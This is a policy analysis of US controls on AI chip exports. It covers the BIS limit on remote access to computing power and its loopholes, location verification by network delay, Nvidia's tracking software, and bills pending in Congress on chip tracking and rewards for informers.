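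A supplier now needs a licence to provide chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The companies are those with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758, so the 758th chip takes a data centre over the limit. National Law Review gives figures for other hardware:

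| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed the limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a supplier send a customer more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence.

An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several connected sites, because BIS adds together "linked data centers" that share resources and workloads. But the limit applies to each data centre rather than to a customer's total, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, 7,000 in all, without any of them reaching 12 million TPP. If it networked those sites to train one large model, they might count as linked, so the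 gap is more useful for running many separate copies of a finished model.

Chips inside the United States are also outside the rule, because nobody has exported them. A Chinese company can still rent them there.

#### What suppliers and data centres must do

Suppliers and data centres now have several duties:

- Before a sale, the supplier must find out whether Chinese or other restricted owners control any of the data centre's customers, directly or indirectly. It needs records of the data centre's own checks to show BIS.
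- When a sale needs no licence, the supplier must still warn the recipient that a later change to restricted use will need one, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.
- A data centre that later begins to provide restricted amounts of computing power must get the licence itself, even if another company imported the chips.
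- Operators that were already providing such amounts when the rule appeared have 90 days to get a licence, which takes them to 17 February 2027. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

The checks also have to cover indirect use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a customer from an unrestricted country that uses the data centre to train a model for a Chinese company. The operator would have to ask its customers about their own clients to detect this.

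BIS also says that a 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Nvidia has warned cloud companies to limit their Chinese clients to 49%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. That would satisfy the 2023 rule but not necessarily the new one. In a data centre with 1,000 eight-chip H100 servers, 49% is 490 servers, about five times as many as it takes to exceed the new limit. The 2023 rule matters more at small sites, where a Chinese company could rent every chip and still stay below the new limit of 12 million TPP.

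#### The exemption for recommender systems

Online shops and social media companies use recommender systems to choose which products or posts to show people. A data centre doesn't need a licence under the new limit if it provides computing power only for such systems and the supplier files a report with BIS. WilmerHale notes that the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial content, and it can't generate new content.

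The Commerce Department's reason is that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. That is plausible, but the chips can also be used for other work. A Chinese internet company could run recommendations during an inspection and train a language model at night. The report to BIS would then contain a false statement, which would help prosecutors later, but only access logs or a look at the software would reveal the switch.

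#### What the limit would have caught

The limit would have applied to much of Megaspeed's known business. Alibaba's subsidiary Apex paid a deposit on systems priced at about $3.45 million each. At that price they were probably whole racks, and four or five racks of recent Nvidia chips exceed 12 million TPP. Nvidia and the server makers would have had to ask who was renting the machines before delivering them.

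None of the six criminal investigations is mainly about rented chips, so the limit would have done little in those cases. If the limit works, it may give Chinese companies more reason to buy smuggled Blackwell chips for use in China, because they will have lost a legal way to use them abroad.

### Can BIS regulate a service?

ECRA gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. A customer in Beijing who rents a chip in Johor receives only the results of a calculation, not any of these items. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the statutory authority for every part of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act to obtain power over remote access, but the bill stalled in the Senate after passing the House in January 2026.

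The government responds that the rule is "a logical extension of existing controls", The Vanguard USA reports. BIS has long been able to require a licence for a chip because of how the buyer will use it, and renting it to a Chinese company is one use. This argument is good for new shipments. It is also fairly good for a data centre that takes on Chinese customers later, because the definition of an in-country transfer includes a change of end use.

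The legal case for requiring a licence is much weaker for operators that were already serving Chinese customers on 19 November. They have not shipped anything or changed how they use the chips, and WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition they would break by continuing that service. But BIS may not need to win that argument, because an operator that wants next year's chips will take the threat of export restrictions seriously even if it thinks a court would reject the licence requirement.

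Congress could settle much of the question. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, and that one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions on remote access. Nvidia lobbied against the BIS rule but now supports giving it a basis in statute.

### Can anyone check who is using the chips?

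BIS has few officers abroad, and they can't tell who is logged in by visiting a data centre. The rule therefore relies on customer records, but a Chinese company can conceal its identity by renting through a firm in a third country with a local director and a plausible website. An operator that earns money from the arrangement has little reason to investigate.

BIS presumes that a supplier knows of a restricted use if the data centre withholds information. This should work well against operators that refuse to answer, but it works less well against those that provide convincing but false records, because the presumption applies only when information is missing.

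Host governments could do more of the checking. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government tracks the chips in local data centres and knows "exactly how they are deployed", according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He offered to help with American checks. But few of the chips sold through Singapore stay there. Malaysia has far more of the data centres that concern Washington, and it lacks basic import records.

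### Will the trade move to a sixth country?

A smuggler who can no longer easily order servers for Malaysia can try another country. Taiwanese prosecutors' August case reportedly involved a route through Japan, which is not one of the five countries. Early reports of the rule also mentioned Norway and South Africa, but BIS left them out.

A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The limit on rented computing power applies to data centres everywhere outside the United States, so a Chinese company faces the same limit in Norway as in Johor. The United Arab Emirates has a separate licence requirement, with an exception for deals between approved companies.

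The second answer is convincing for renting, since a large data centre takes a long time to build and moving it would not change the rule. But smuggling needs only a warehouse and a false customer, which a smuggler could set up in a new country well before Commerce noticed the pattern and added that country to the list.

### What lawful buyers pay

Companies in the five countries must now wait for chips they could previously buy freely. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that he expected "delays of months" for new projects involving companies with Chinese links. Lenders won't finance a data centre without knowing when its chips will arrive.

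Nvidia reportedly reacted immediately, telling its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Hendrichs expects the rule to hurt operators with Chinese customers most, but also telecoms companies, research institutes and governments that want to own their chips. Those that rent chips from an American cloud company will be less affected. The exception therefore gives American cloud companies an advantage over local rivals, including those with no Chinese customers.

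The government points to case-by-case review and to the exception itself. Shipments already on their way when the rule appeared could also proceed if they were completed within 30 days. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. But an honest Malaysian university still doesn't know how long it will wait for a licence, and BIS was processing licences more slowly even before it added five countries to its workload. Much of the burden will depend on whether the bureau gets the staff it has asked for.

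### How signal delay shows where a chip is

BIS knows from a chip's licence where the chip is supposed to be. Location verification checks whether it is still there by measuring how quickly it replies to a server in a known place.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to reach the chip and come back, so the greatest possible distance is:

distance ≤ (speed × reply time) / 2

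Each millisecond of delay therefore allows for at most 100 kilometres between the server and the chip. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip that is supposed to be in Johor, just across the border, and gets a reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area further, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

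The method is better at confirming that a chip is in a permitted location than at proving that it is in a forbidden one. Cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay, so a reply after 45 milliseconds could come from Shanghai or from a data centre in Johor with a poor connection. Someone trying to cheat can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer, because nothing can make the signal travel faster.

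However, someone could have a machine in Johor reply on behalf of a chip in Shanghai. To prevent this, the chip has to sign its reply with a secret key that can't be copied. If the machine in Johor forwarded the message to Shanghai for a signature, the extra distance would measurably delay the reply.

#### How accurate is it?

There is little public evidence of how accurately Nvidia's software locates chips. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that it is about as precise as ordinary internet location services. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* says the software estimates which country a chip is in. Nvidia doesn't appear to have published tests that measure the software's errors, or tests in which someone tries to fool it.

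Country-level tracking would be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, but it would be less reliable near China's border. A 300-kilometre radius around Hanoi, for example, includes part of southern China.

### What Nvidia offers

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is free software that chip owners install on their servers. It reports each chip's condition, power use and workload to Nvidia. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neocloud" providers (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool can verify the identity and location of chips for BIS audits. So far it covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the median estimate of 140,000 smuggled into China in 2024 alone.

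The software checks a chip's identity by collecting measurements that the chip signs with a certificate built into its hardware. An Nvidia service then compares the measurements with the expected values. The check runs daily or on demand, but Nvidia supports it only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. The software can monitor an H100 or H200 but can't confirm the chip's identity this way, and it doesn't support the older A100 at all.

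This rules out a full check in many of the known cases. The Florida defendants allegedly delivered 400 A100s, and Hsu dealt in H100s and H200s. Some of the servers in the Supermicro case contained B200s, which are Blackwell chips, so the tool could have tested those. Instead of counting labelled boxes in a warehouse, an auditor with the sales list could have requested a signed reply from every B200 sold to Company-1. Dummy servers couldn't have produced those replies. But the new requirement would have applied only if Nvidia had treated Company-1 as a neocloud.

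A recent discovery in Shanghai is a better test of what the tool could do. Bloomberg found Blackwell hardware in a data centre there, and the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. If the software had still been running, its slow replies should have raised suspicion. A smuggler would probably have removed it or kept the servers offline. Nvidia would then have lost contact with a group of expensive chips shipped to Malaysia, which should also prompt an inspection.

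So the tool's effectiveness depends on what happens after chips stop responding. Honest operators also switch servers off, replace parts and lose connections, so Nvidia would need to set a deadline for an explanation and stop supplying customers who miss it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any procedure or penalty for operators that don't comply.

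Location checks would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. A chip in Malaysia would pass every check even if a company in Beijing were using it remotely.

### Security and privacy

Nvidia used to resist proposals for tracking devices in its chips. An industry group it belongs to said tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Nvidia has since rolled out tracking of its own, which weakens the doubt about feasibility, at least for finding the rough location of newer chips.

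Security is a more serious worry. A hidden channel that lets a manufacturer or government control a chip could also let a hacker in, and foreign customers might buy Chinese chips to avoid that risk. Nvidia responds that Fleet Intelligence only monitors chips. TechSpot notes that it can't switch off a chip or change how it works, and customers can inspect the code of the part they install. That should reassure honest buyers, but it also means a smuggled chip will keep working after Nvidia discovers it.

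Privacy is a stronger objection, because the tool collects much more than location. Records of power use and workload could show how busy a cloud company is, and perhaps when a customer is training a large model. Some foreign companies will dislike sending these records to an American supplier that prepares location data for US audits. A tool designed just to stop diversion could collect only each chip's identity and reply time.

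US authorities have reportedly also hidden trackers in some AI chip shipments, which doesn't require the buyer's cooperation. But a tracker in the packaging would be useless once the servers were repacked, as the servers Company-1 bought allegedly were.

### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia can change or drop its requirement, which doesn't bind AMD. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or monitor the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

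The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, and the Senate later included it in its version of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that in November the administration was discussing the chip measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed from lawmakers to include the bill in the final version, according to Eastland. Congress must still pass that version and the president must sign it. The chances are good, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

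The duty to report might have helped sooner than the tracking would. If the chip manufacturer in the Georgia case had been required to report that it couldn't verify the first Thai customer, BIS could have warned other suppliers before the alleged second attempt. A report about Company-1 would also have been valuable, if anyone at Nvidia had credible information about it.

How well tracking works will depend on how Commerce writes the requirement. If "inventory monitoring" can mean a list that the customer fills in, a dishonest customer will list chips that have gone to China as if it still had them. A digitally signed reply from each chip would be far harder to fake. Either way, the law would probably do little about the H100s and H200s that are already abroad.

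### Rewards for informers

An employee may know about a false customer long before BIS does. BIS can already pay for information, but the Stop Stealing our Chips Act would entitle informers to a predictable share of the fines. People whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10% to 30% of the amount collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. For a penalty the size of Applied Materials', that would be $25 million to $76 million.

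BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure reporting channel. After receiving a credible report, it would have 60 days to open an investigation and would have to update the whistleblower every 30 days. Employers could not dismiss or harass people for reporting lawfully. Rewards would come from a fund financed by export fines. Federal employees acting within their duties and people on terrorism or sanctions lists could not claim them.

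The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House. Like the bills to raise fines, it will lapse if it doesn't become law by 3 January 2027.

Whistleblower rewards seem well suited to the Supermicro case. Sun allegedly planned for about 100 workers to set up the dummy servers, and compliance staff had already stopped some of Company-1's shipments. If BIS collected $1.02 billion from Supermicro, the maximum for $510 million of unlicensed exports, the smallest possible reward would be $102 million. Any of those people would have had a strong incentive to call BIS before the inspectors arrived. It is realistic to expect someone to come forward, since the Singapore police's largest AI server case began with an anonymous tip.

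Rewards are a much weaker incentive when there is little to collect. A dealer like Janford Realtor may have few assets, and 30% of an unpaid fine is worth nothing. Lambda's $2 million penalty was suspended, so it would have produced no reward unless BIS activated it. Rewards also can't expose violations that nobody recognises, such as Coastal PVA's.

A large reward could encourage people to delay reporting while the violation and the possible fine grow, or to go to BIS without telling a compliance department that could have stopped the next shipment. Waiting is risky, though, because a colleague might report first. BIS might also receive more weak or malicious tips than its agents can handle, although the 60-day deadline applies only to credible tips.

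The people who know most about a diversion are often abroad. A warehouse worker in Malaysia could perhaps claim a reward, but an American ban on retaliation would be hard to enforce against a Malaysian employer. Confidentiality would matter more to that worker than the ban, but BIS would struggle to guarantee it if local police had to be given the tip before anyone could search the warehouse.
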